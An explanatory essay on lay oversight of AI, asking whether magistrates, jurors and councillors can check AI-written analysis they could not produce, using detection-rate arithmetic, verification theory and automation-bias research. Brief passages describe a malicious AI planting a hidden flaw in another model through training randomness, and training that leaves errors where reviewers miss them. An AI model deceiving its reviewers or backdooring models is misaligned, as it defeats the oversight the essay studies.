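# Lay oversight of AI: can non-specialists check work they could not produce?

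## Who the lay overseers are and what counts as a meaningful check

Lay oversight of AI is the practice of giving people without specialist training the authority to accept or reject analysis that an AI system has written. Courts and councils have long asked people to judge expert work they could not have done themselves. But AI systems can now write the analysis, quickly and on almost any subject, and lawmakers have begun to name a human checker as the safeguard, as the EU did in Article 14 of its AI Act.

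A lay overseer is a person with authority to accept or reject an output who lacks the training to produce it. Whether someone is a lay overseer therefore depends on the output. A magistrate who spent thirty years as an accountant is not one when checking accounts, but a senior judge is one when checking a DNA statistic. Most research on human oversight is about other overseers. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), oversight is typically assigned to experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures, because it requires expert judgement.

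### Magistrates, jurors and elected officials

Lay magistrates in England and Wales are unpaid volunteers. They sit for at least 13 days a year in benches of three and need no legal experience or qualifications, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *What is a magistrate*. A legal adviser makes sure they follow the correct guidelines and procedures but doesn't help them judge technical evidence, such as an estimate of a phone's location. Magistrates try cases, decide on bail, pass sentence and approve search warrants, and some hear family cases such as adoption, as Hans, Diamond and colleagues set out in *Judgment by Peers* (2024).

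AI output mostly reaches lay magistrates indirectly. The pilots in magistrates' courts that David Lammy, then Justice Secretary, described in *We are calling time on the justice system of the past* are for legal advisers and district judges, who are salaried professionals. In family cases, AI output can also reach lay magistrates in a social worker's report. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reported concern that transcription tools are damaging the integrity of such documents.

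The magistrates' share of the work is set to grow. In *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026), the Ministry of Justice dropped most of its plan for trials by judge alone but kept its proposal to let magistrates impose longer sentences. According to JUSTICE, a law reform charity, the maximum would rise from 12 months to 18 or 24, and defendants would lose the right to choose a Crown Court trial for offences that either court can hear. The bill had reached its report stage in the House of Lords by November 2026.

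A jury is a group of ordinary citizens, usually without legal training, who decide a case together. Lammy said that 3% of criminal trial cases go before a jury. Jurors encounter AI output as evidence when one side presents a machine's result or an expert witness relies on one. The reforms would send long, technical fraud trials to a judge alone. The ministry said this was because months-long trials burden jurors, and did not mention how well jurors understand the accounts.

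Councillors and members of parliament are elected without being tested on subjects such as hydrology or public finance. They see AI output in the reports and briefings that officials and consultants draft with AI. They have more options than jurors because they can question the people behind a report, ask for a second opinion or postpone the vote.

Hans and colleagues report that almost two-thirds of the world's countries use lay people to decide criminal cases. The usual argument for this is that lay people bring the community's values and range of experience into the decision, and the usual worry is that they may not be competent. Training is the obvious remedy, but Hans and colleagues cite an argument about the English magistracy that the more training magistrates receive, the less the court reflects the community.

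Few researchers have run experiments on magistrates or elected officials, so most figures on how well people check AI come from other groups, and some come from AI models checking one another.

### Four things a checker may be asked

Suppose a council committee receives an AI-written report that recommends against building a flood wall. A councillor can ask whether the facts are true, such as whether the river really peaked at 2.1 metres and whether the wall would really cost £4 million. The councillor can also ask whether the method is suitable, since a projection based on average rainfall covers ordinary years, and the wall is meant for extreme ones. The report may also leave something out, such as the housing estate that the same council approved upstream last spring. Finally, the councillor can ask whether it is acceptable for the town to keep its money and live with, say, a one-in-fifty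 chance of a flood each year.

Only the question of acceptability needs no specialist knowledge. A hydrologist is no more entitled than a councillor to say how much risk the town should bear. Checking the facts requires access to the records and the skill to read them, and checking the method requires nearly the same training as doing the analysis. Omissions may be the hardest to catch, because the checker has to know what a complete report would contain. A councillor who happens to remember the housing estate will notice that it is missing, but a council can hardly rely on that.

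*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, listing the detection of inaccurate outputs and normative judgements about justice and fairness as separate parts of an overseer's work. In practice the two are hard to separate, because the value judgement depends on the analysis. A councillor may reasonably accept a risk that the analysis puts at one in fifty, but if the true risk is one in ten, that judgement does not apply to the risk the town actually faces.

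### What makes a check meaningful

A meaningful check is a review that makes the final decisions more accurate than accepting every output would. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses nearly the same test. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions, as opposed to a formality. A check can fail this test if the overseer misses the AI's errors or adds new ones by overruling the AI when it was right.

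The definition uses deference as its benchmark. Deference means accepting an output because of its source, without testing its content. If an overseer always defers, the final answers are exactly as accurate as the AI's. The EDPS notes that people who feel unqualified to challenge a system may defer to its apparent expertise, which can lead to automation bias (giving a machine's output too much weight).

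*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* cites four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A magistrate or councillor has causal power because their office lets them make the decision. They may lack epistemic access, which here means knowing enough to tell when to use that power.

Calculating whether a check meets the definition requires three numbers. AI accuracy, p, is the share of the AI's outputs that are correct. The detection rate, h, is the share of wrong outputs that the checker rejects. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the checker rejects.

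Take a question with only two possible answers, so that rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the other one. The AI is right in a share p of cases. The checker leaves a fraction 1 − f of those alone, and they end as correct decisions: p(1 − f) in all. In the remaining share, 1 − p, the AI is wrong. The checker rejects a fraction h of those, and each rejection lands on the right answer, which adds (1 − p)h. So

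final accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h

Deference would have given p. Subtracting p leaves (1 − p)h − pf, the errors caught minus the correct answers spoiled, and this is positive only if

h/f > p/(1 − p)

Put differently, more than half of the checker's rejections have to fall on outputs that really were wrong.

A checker who catches half of the errors and wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten (h = 0.5, f = 0.1) can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often the AI is right. If the AI is right 75% of the time, 250 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The checker corrects 125 of these and spoils 75 of the 750 right ones, so accuracy rises from 75% to 80%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the checker corrects 25 of the 50 wrong answers and spoils 95 of the 950 right ones, so accuracy falls from 95% to 88%. The checker is equally skilled in both cases, but in the second there are fewer errors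 to catch and more correct answers to spoil.

| AI accuracy (p) | Ratio h/f needed to beat deference | Final accuracy with h = 0.5, f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 80% |
| 95% | 19 | 88% |
| 99% | 99 | 89.6% |

This checker's ratio is 5, which is enough only if the AI is right less than about 83% of the time. To improve on a 99% accurate AI while catching half of its errors, the checker could wrongly reject at most about one in 200 correct outputs.

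### Suspicion is not skill

A checker can catch nearly every error and still do harm by rejecting correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models, not people, accept or reject restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's criteria. Taken together, the models caught at least 99% of the errors. But the model with the most false alarms also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and 96% when they came with a detailed account of the steps the AI claimed to have taken. On a yes/no question, a checker with perfect detection and a 58% false alarm rate would improve on the AI's answers only if the AI was right less than 63% of the time. With a 96% false alarm rate, that limit drops to 51%, barely above chance.

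Chen and colleagues use signal detection theory, which explains h and f in terms of the checker's sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity is how different sound and flawed work look to the checker, and the criterion is how much doubt the checker needs before rejecting work. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the same theory to human overseers in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, do not detect a shift in the criterion.

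The distinction matters for lay overseers because they can change their criterion without learning anything about the subject. Someone who rejects an output only when very sure will catch fewer errors, but the ratio of h to f will normally rise. In principle, a checker with any sensitivity can therefore do better than deferring to the AI by being strict enough about when to object, but the gain may be tiny. The standard textbook assumption is that the checker's impressions of sound and of flawed work follow two bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, the checker in the example, using the best possible criterion for a 95% accurate AI, would reach about 95.1% accuracy. This meets the definition of a meaningful check but is a weak safeguard, because it catches only roughly one error in twenty.

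### Where the simple formula bends

The formula gives every mistake equal weight, unlike courts. If missing an error does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the ratio needed at 95% accuracy falls from 19 to 4.75, which makes the checker with a ratio of 5 narrowly worth having.

Checking also takes time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for this with a rule: review is worthwhile only if q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the chance that the output is correct, r the chance of an error remaining after review, c the cost of the review and L the loss from an error. If c is zero, the rule matches the definition of a meaningful check. As c rises, review must reduce the chance of error by more to be worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a similar trade-off with an AI reviewer of financial statements, which was told that looking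 up a line took 3 minutes and a missed error would lose 10 hours. With those figures, checking every line is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 4.5%. The reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing, switching between the two near the break-even point. A tired councillor may not be so consistent, but has the same incentive to stop reading once the AI seems good enough.

Most reports do not answer a yes/no question, so rejecting a bad flood report does not produce a good one. If rejecting a wrong output leads to a right decision only half the time, while each false alarm still loses a right decision, the required ratio of correct rejections to false alarms doubles. The required ratio can also fall, for example when a false alarm only means that the committee gets the same report back a month later.

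The assumption that h and f stay constant as p changes may be false. Human inspectors miss a disproportionate number of rare targets (*Flow-by-Flow*, 2026), so the detection rate may fall as better AI raises the required ratio. The overseer also usually doesn't know p. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls AI performance "jagged", meaning that the same system can excel at a hard task and fail at an easier one. A magistrate who has read forty good summaries may therefore have learned very little about whether the risk estimate in the next file is reliable.

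*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) raises a more basic difficulty, which is that developers often build these systems to outperform human experts. If they succeed, the required ratio becomes hard for even a specialist to meet.

### What the views disagree about

People disagree about whether overseers who could not have produced an analysis can get their ratio of detections to false alarms above p/(1 − p) when the AI is as accurate as the systems that now write such analysis. One view is that they can, because checking an answer generally takes less skill than finding it, especially when the answer comes with material that makes it easy to confirm. A more pessimistic view is that a lay check is mostly a formality, in which overseers who cannot find the faults defer to the AI and approve its work. A third view is that lay people do not need to follow the content, because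 they can judge its source indirectly by its track record, whether independent experts agree with it, and how well it stands up to questions.

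## The view that checking is easier than producing

Most people can judge things they could never make. A football crowd can tell which side is winning, and a shopper can compare two phones without being able to build either. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, used both examples in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) to support the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Alignment research aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. Leike planned for AI systems to do most of this research while people focused on judging the results.

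The best figures in that essay come from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers need about three hours each to judge one. Yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree about 62% of the time, so 77% is less impressive than it sounds. Two committees can also agree because both missed the same mistake. Still, reviewers do seem to learn something about a paper in a combined twelve hours of reading.

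The AI researcher Jason Wei made a similar case in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether the site leaks private messages. Wei adds that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. Once somebody has written the answer key for a maths contest, or a thorough set of tests for a program, checking each new answer takes seconds and very little skill.

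### Hard to find, quick to confirm

Computer science has a precise version of this idea. Suppose someone wants to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051. They can try dividing it by each prime number in turn, and will succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Someone who already has the answer, 83 × 97, needs only one multiplication to confirm it. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them in an instant, but even the fastest computers may be unable to find them from their product.

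The two factors are a certificate, which means extra material supplied with an answer that lets someone confirm it with little work. A completed sudoku grid is another. Filling it in may take an evening, but checking it only means confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. The checker doesn't need to be good at sudoku. The analogy is attractive for lay oversight because a good certificate makes up for skill that the checker lacks.

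NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is in NP if the puzzle can be any size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly from scratch. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, then for some problems finding an answer is harder than checking it.

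However, the definition covers only the answer "yes". A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but if a large puzzle has none, there may be no short way to show it. Similarly, if somebody tells a councillor that the flood report ignores the housing estate upstream, the councillor can search the report for the estate's name and look up the planning decision, but no comparable check could show that the report ignores nothing important. Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, uses this difference by rewarding each system for pointing out faults in the other's case.

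### A proof that nobody could read

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI system, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. Alpöge posted a four-page note and no paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). The proof existed only as code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Reading one of the 17 million lines of code every five seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would take almost twelve years.

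In Lean, every step of a proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects any that doesn't follow, regardless of who wrote the proof or how clever the idea behind it was. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day after the release. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checking programs had accepted the proof, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

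The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also ran a separate check, and in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) he reported that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel also found no errors. On the day Alpöge released the code, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by a human author. That draft had no such certificate, so its readers had to look for mistakes in the text. Torres notes that some of them, using AI models, reported problems within hours.

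The kernel of a proof assistant such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't confirm that the statement means what people think it means. Textbooks usually introduce the zeta function as an infinite sum, which settles on a finite value only for some inputs. Lean assigns 0 to an infinite sum that doesn't settle. Someone who copied the textbook sum into Lean would therefore create a vast region of spurious zeros, and their "Riemann hypothesis" would be a different, false statement. Noticing this takes some knowledge of both number theory and Lean.

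In this case experts in both had vetted the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof appeared, so anyone is unlikely to have shaped it to fit the proof. With the certificate, experts had to check only one statement and the definitions behind it instead of 17 million lines. But a layperson still can't do that check and has to take the experts' word for what the statement means.

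The certificate also doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI systems, but it still relies on thirteen assumptions it doesn't prove. A mathematician who only needs the result can accept this, but it would be more of a problem for a magistrate, who has to give reasons for a decision.

### Problems without a certificate

NP is a poor guide to how often checking is easy, because by definition it includes only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. For example, any programmer can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

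Leike and Wei both give everyday exceptions. Leike points out that writing one's signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Wei observes that anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. AI-written reports are much more like essays than sudokus, and Wei says that checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it.

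A good reply to the example of the program that stops is that a supervisor doesn't have to judge every possible program. They can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a simpler one. A council could likewise refuse to consider any report that doesn't include its working. This is sensible, but a councillor who sends back everything they can't follow will reject most of the sound hydrology along with the unsound. Their false alarm rate will then be close to their detection rate, and the formula for a meaningful check shows that such a check helps only if the AI is wrong about as often as it is right.

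The reply also assumes that work is usually right if it looks plainly right. Leike concedes that this assumption may fail if someone has built the work to deceive. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a hidden flaw in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in that model's training, and a reviewer who did not know the technique would miss it. The assumption can also fail without malice. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), optimisation concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper is about alignment research, but the mechanism looks general, because training a system on reviewers' approval will tend to remove the errors they notice and leave the rest.

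### Easier for an expert, or for anyone?

The claim that checking is easier than producing compares how hard two tasks are for the same person. It is almost no use to a councillor who could never write a flood model, because checking one could be easier than writing it and still be far too hard. The councillor needs to be able to check the model in the time available, with the skills they already have.

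Several of the favourite examples of checking being easier than producing involve specialist checkers, so they don't show that non-specialists can check work they could not produce. NeurIPS reviewers are machine-learning researchers who write such papers themselves. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, still expects people to be able to follow the work of a human-level automated alignment researcher, because "it’s our domain of expertise after all". In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds it hard to see how average M-Turkers, people who do small paid tasks online, could successfully evaluate new research in string theory, even with AI assistance.

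Nutritional supplements may be Leike's most relevant example for lay oversight. Finding out what is in a pill requires expensive laboratory equipment, so buyers can only take it and see how they feel. Leike says low-quality products often flood such markets when there is little regulation.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) directly compared solving with checking, though in AI models rather than people. Three leading models of the time were given 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions. Human graders, most of them with advanced training in mathematics, marked all 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. Each model also marked its own steps. On all but a few problems, the models marked a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving.

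A model that marked every step correct would have scored the same on both measures, so the result means the models' marking was a meaningful check on their own work. Pandit and colleagues see this as a hopeful sign that a checker may not need to be as capable as the system it checks.

Pandit and colleagues report much less hopeful results for weaker checkers, which approved almost everything. Judging from the published averages, Llama 3.3 70B, one of the weakest, caught only about 10% of the wrong steps while passing about 98% of the right ones. Another checker approved a proof that skipped a necessary case, an omission the human graders noticed. Models that were better at solving hard problems were generally better at checking, so the researchers suggest that checking may require a basic level of solving ability. People may differ from language models in this respect, but the experiment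 gives no reason to assume that a lay overseer can check work without that ability.

Mistakes also became harder to find as the solver improved. All three models most easily caught the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver of the three. If the same is true of reports, better AI will make fewer errors, but each one will be harder for a councillor to spot.

### Five checks on one flood report

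A report can be partly checkable, because its claims differ in how hard they are to check. Suppose the AI-written flood report runs to 30 pages, cites 40 sources and comes with a spreadsheet. The table lists five checks from quickest to slowest. The times are rough estimates.

| Check | Who can do it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Do the cited sources exist? | Anyone with internet access | 1–2 hours |
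| Do they support what the report claims? | A careful reader who can get hold of them, with help on technical passages | 10–15 hours |
| Is the arithmetic right? | Anyone comfortable with spreadsheets, if the report shows its working | 1 hour to a day |
| Is the method suitable? | A hydrologist, and an economist for the costs | Several days |
| What has the report left out? | Someone who knows the subject and the area | No natural end point |

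The first check is worth making because fabricated citations have appeared in published government reports. The second is where lay checking starts to take a lot of time. It requires patience more than training, but few councillors can spare two working days for one agenda item.

Passing the quick checks is weak evidence that a report would pass the slower ones. Suppose the report says that a flood would do £5 million of damage and has a one-in-fifty chance of happening each year. The average damage is then £100,000 a year, or £3 million over 30 years without the usual adjustment for future costs. The wall would cost £4 million, so the report recommends against it. A councillor can confirm the arithmetic with a calculator in a couple of minutes.

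But the one-in-fifty figure might come from average rainfall and ignore the new housing estate. If the true chance were one in ten, the average damage would be £15 million over 30 years, and the town should probably build the wall. The recommendation would then be wrong even if every source existed and every sum was correct. A councillor who had spent two days checking all this would probably trust the report more than before.

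Wei's "verifier's law" gives a reason to expect this pattern. Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If so, developers will find it easiest to train away false citations and bad sums, and the remaining errors will increasingly be unsuitable methods and missing facts, which lay overseers are least able to catch.

AI tools can help with the easier checks, but they have weaknesses too. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight fairly small AI models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, as the optimistic view would predict. The researchers then changed a fact and trained the models on the new version. The models gave the new answer to an open question, but when asked to check a statement, they could confirm both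 the new answer and the old one. An AI checker that worked from memory might therefore approve a flood estimate that the environment agency had since revised. Looking up the current figure would avoid this mistake.

### Writing gets cheaper faster than checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe AI's effect on the economy in terms of two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and on how long a decision's consequences take to appear. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

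In Hard2Verify, human graders spent more than 500 hours on 200 solutions, or about two and a half hours on each, including several rounds of review. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models that wrote the solutions, took at most about 15 minutes to write one. Checking took at least ten times as long as writing, even though the graders were specialists and had the official solutions. A mathematician might still have found it easier to mark one of these solutions than to write it, but that comparison matters less when a machine does the writing.

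Catalini and colleagues are most worried about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. They argue that organisations profit from using such work unchecked, because they keep the savings while much of the risk falls on others. For example, a council that doesn't pay a hydrologist to check a flood assessment saves the fee, but residents by the river bear most of the risk. They also predict that specialist checkers will become scarcer, since people acquire expertise by doing the routine work that AI is taking over. Having one AI system check another may not solve the problem, because both may miss the same errors. These claims come from a theoretical model, and the paper doesn't measure how fast the cost of automating or verifying work is changing in courts or councils.

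Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that writing a plausible scientific paper used to take so much time and expertise that the effort filtered out some of the bad ones. AI has weakened that filter without making papers correspondingly easier to check. The same probably applies to consultants' reports and to the technical objections that residents send to a planning committee. A committee with 60 hours a month for checking can check four documents that need 15 hours each. If it receives eight, it has to leave half unchecked or give each one half the time it needs.

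This argument is weaker where something other than the cost of writing limits the number of documents. Cheaper reports on defendants don't bring more defendants before a magistrates' court. But each report may get longer and include analysis that nobody would have paid for before.

The effort needed to check work isn't fixed either, and Ma proposes a way to reduce it. Authors would publish a "blueprint" alongside each paper, a map showing which evidence and assumptions support each claim. Each author would do this extra work once, and it would save time for every later reader. The idea comes from Lean projects, in which mathematicians break a long proof into small pieces so that many people, including non-experts, can work on them separately. Ma claims only that a blueprint makes a scientific argument easier to inspect, not that it can prove the argument correct.

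A blueprint of the flood report would show that the one-in-fifty figure depends on an assumption of average rainfall. A councillor could then ask a hydrologist whether that assumption is sound, which might take a phone call instead of several days. The blueprint would help less with the housing estate, because an outline of the report's argument can't include something the author never considered.

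## The view that a lay check is mostly a formality

Public bodies often answer worries about an algorithm by promising that a person will review its output. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that such promises give a false sense of security. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight. The overseers include judges, police officers and caseworkers, who at least know their own field. If they cannot check an algorithm's output properly, a councillor reading a flood model probably can't either.

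### Green's argument

Green starts from the premise that people cannot do what the policies ask. An overseer should overrule the algorithm when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, but Green cites research in which people did both badly. Working conditions can make this harder. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes Green as saying that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

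An example from In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* shows why even a trained overseer may struggle. An AI system diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, and doctors diagnose 80%. Suppose each diagnosis is a yes/no question and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 260 times, and the machine will be right in 180 of those. A doctor who overruled it at every disagreement would lower accuracy from 90% to 80%. To improve on the machine's accuracy, the doctor needs some way to identify the 80 disagreements in which the machine is wrong.

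Green then argues that the policies make flawed systems easier to adopt. One example is the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a risk score from a commercial program called COMPAS. Loomis couldn't examine how the program calculated the score, because the company treated its method as a trade secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court let judges keep using such scores, partly because judges are free to disregard them, though that freedom is little protection if judges can't tell which scores to disregard.

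Finally, blame moves to the human. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit, after face recognition software matched a poor image from a shop's camera to his old driving licence photo. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The detectives had done too little to confirm the match, but the department had chosen to rely on them to catch the software's mistakes. The EDPS warns against using a human reviewer to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

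Most of the argument depends on the claim that lay overseers can't catch most errors. If they could, it would be sensible to rely on them and fair to blame a careless one. The claim could easily be true of flood models and false of invoices. The claim that the promise of a human check helps governments adopt these systems is harder to test, because nobody knows how many they would have dropped without it. A council that admitted its members could not check AI-written flood reports might hire a hydrologist, or it might use the reports unchecked.

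Green's alternative is "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its human check works. The public would then review the agency's case and could reject it. Lay people would still have the final say, but over the whole system instead of each output. A councillor who can't find the flaw in a flood model can still understand a trial in which reviewers caught only 12 of 100 planted errors.

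### How automation bias works

Automation bias leads to commission errors, in which people follow wrong output, and omission errors, in which they miss something the output leaves out. A councillor who accepts a wrong flood estimate despite having the correct one on file makes a commission error. A councillor who knows about the new housing estate but doesn't think of it because the report never mentions it makes an omission error.

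Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an early experiment, published in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes how 80 students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer, using a joystick to stay on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were.

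Each student faced 100 events over eight flights. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave wrong advice on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events, according to Aviation Today (2000). The aided students also followed the wrong advice about 65% of the time, although their other instruments contradicted it. They still did better overall, averaging 88.7 correct responses against 83.7 for the students who had only the instruments.

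Someone who always followed the aid would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. On these averages, the students corrected 5.6 of its 12 errors but got 5 of the other 88 events wrong, probably more through slips than through deliberate refusals to follow it. Their supervision therefore gained less than one event in 100, even with infallible gauges in front of them. They were undergraduates earning course credit, so the percentages can't be applied to magistrates reading reports. More recent experiments have measured automation bias with AI-written analysis.

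Too much faith in the aid doesn't explain the result, because the students underestimated its reliability. They thought it was about 81% or 82% reliable, when it was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving advice. Professional pilots showed a similar gap between belief and action. In a simulator, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, though the researchers had reminded them of five other signs to look for. They then wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) cites error rates of around 55% in flight-simulator studies where the information needed to catch the error was available. A notice that AI can make mistakes may therefore do little, because people can believe it and still follow the AI's advice.

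In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed these errors to how people divide their limited attention. People tend to focus on whatever seems to need it most, so they watch a reliable machine less than a joystick that needs constant attention. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they learn that looking away is safe and watch the machine even less. People can also look straight at the contradicting evidence without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in both novices and experts, and concluded that training and instructions could not reliably prevent them.

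A magistrate could learn in the same way. If one output in 50 is wrong, there is a 45% chance that the first 40 are all correct. A magistrate who notices only half of the errors has a 67% chance of getting through those 40 without noticing any. Careful reading will seem like a waste of time to a magistrate who has noticed no errors in 40 outputs.

Sitting in threes may not protect magistrates from automation bias. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. One possible reason is that people make less effort when they share a task, which Skitka and colleagues suggest can happen even when their only teammate is a computer. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of following but not errors of missing.

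Inattention can explain why people miss errors they would have seen if they had looked properly, but a lay overseer may look properly and still see nothing wrong. *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Stein's essay on everyday AI use, points out that people without expertise may not know what a good answer looks like, so they judge by fluency and structure. They may also get no sign that anything has gone wrong, and so no reason to look harder. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can lead organisations to respond with training or new procedures that don't address every cause. For example, telling councillors to concentrate won't help if they can't read a flood model.

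### When not checking is reasonable

People may also skip a check because it isn't worth the time. Suppose one output in 50 is wrong, the checker catches half of the errors, and each check takes 30 minutes. Among 100 outputs there will be about two errors. The checker will spend 50 hours on all 100 and catch one of them. In general,

hours per caught error = c / ((1 − p)h)

where c is the time per check in hours, p is the AI's accuracy and h is the detection rate. The table shows what happens when each check still takes 30 minutes but the AI or the checker changes.

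| Share of outputs that are wrong | Hours per caught error if the checker catches half | Hours per caught error if the checker catches one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 in 50 | 50 | 250 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

A 50-hour check is worth doing if the error would do more harm than the loss of the checker's time. Wrongly keeping a defendant in custody for a month takes away about 700 hours of that person's freedom, so a magistrate's check would be well worth it. Not building a wall that the town needed could cost millions of pounds. But the same effort would be wasted on summaries of routine letters, where a mistake might waste somebody's afternoon.

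False alarms add to the time it takes to catch an error. If the checker also rejects one correct output in ten, each caught error comes with about ten false alarms. If each false alarm takes five hours to sort out, catching one error takes nearly 100 hours in total. And if rejecting an output means choosing the opposite answer, this checker will do more harm than good however little time the checks take, because they are only 5 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a correct one, and would need to be more than 49 times as likely.

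The reasons people give for not checking fit this account quite well. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 24% of the people surveyed said they rarely or never checked. Some thought the AI was usually accurate, others said their uses weren't important enough, and one was using AI to be quick and saw checking as an extra step. These reasons correspond to the error rate, the consequences of an error and the effort of checking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the number of wrong outputs people accepted also varied with the trade-off between the effort and benefits of checking, and that people engaged more when checking took less effort or the consequences of a mistake were more obvious.

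This is why a machine that is rarely wrong discourages checking. If its error rate falls from one in 50 to one in 1,000, the same checker needs 1,000 hours to catch an error instead of 50, and most errors would not be worth looking for. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, which shows that supervisors must be paid more to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate. Better accuracy also doesn't guarantee less total harm. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because AI has made them easier to develop. Even if better screening halves its error rate, the agency will approve 50% more harmful applications.

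The person who skips the check benefits while others bear most of the risk, as with the council that saves a hydrologist's fee. If nobody is likely to trace a missed error to the magistrate, one who thinks only of their own time would stop checking long before the public would want them to.

The effort of checking doesn't fully explain why people follow bad advice, though. The students in the flight simulator needed only to look at another part of the screen to check the aid, and they thought it was wrong almost one time in five, but they still usually followed its bad advice. Perhaps even a glance wasn't worth the effort because they had little at stake, but that is harder to believe of pilots dealing with an engine fire, even in a simulator.

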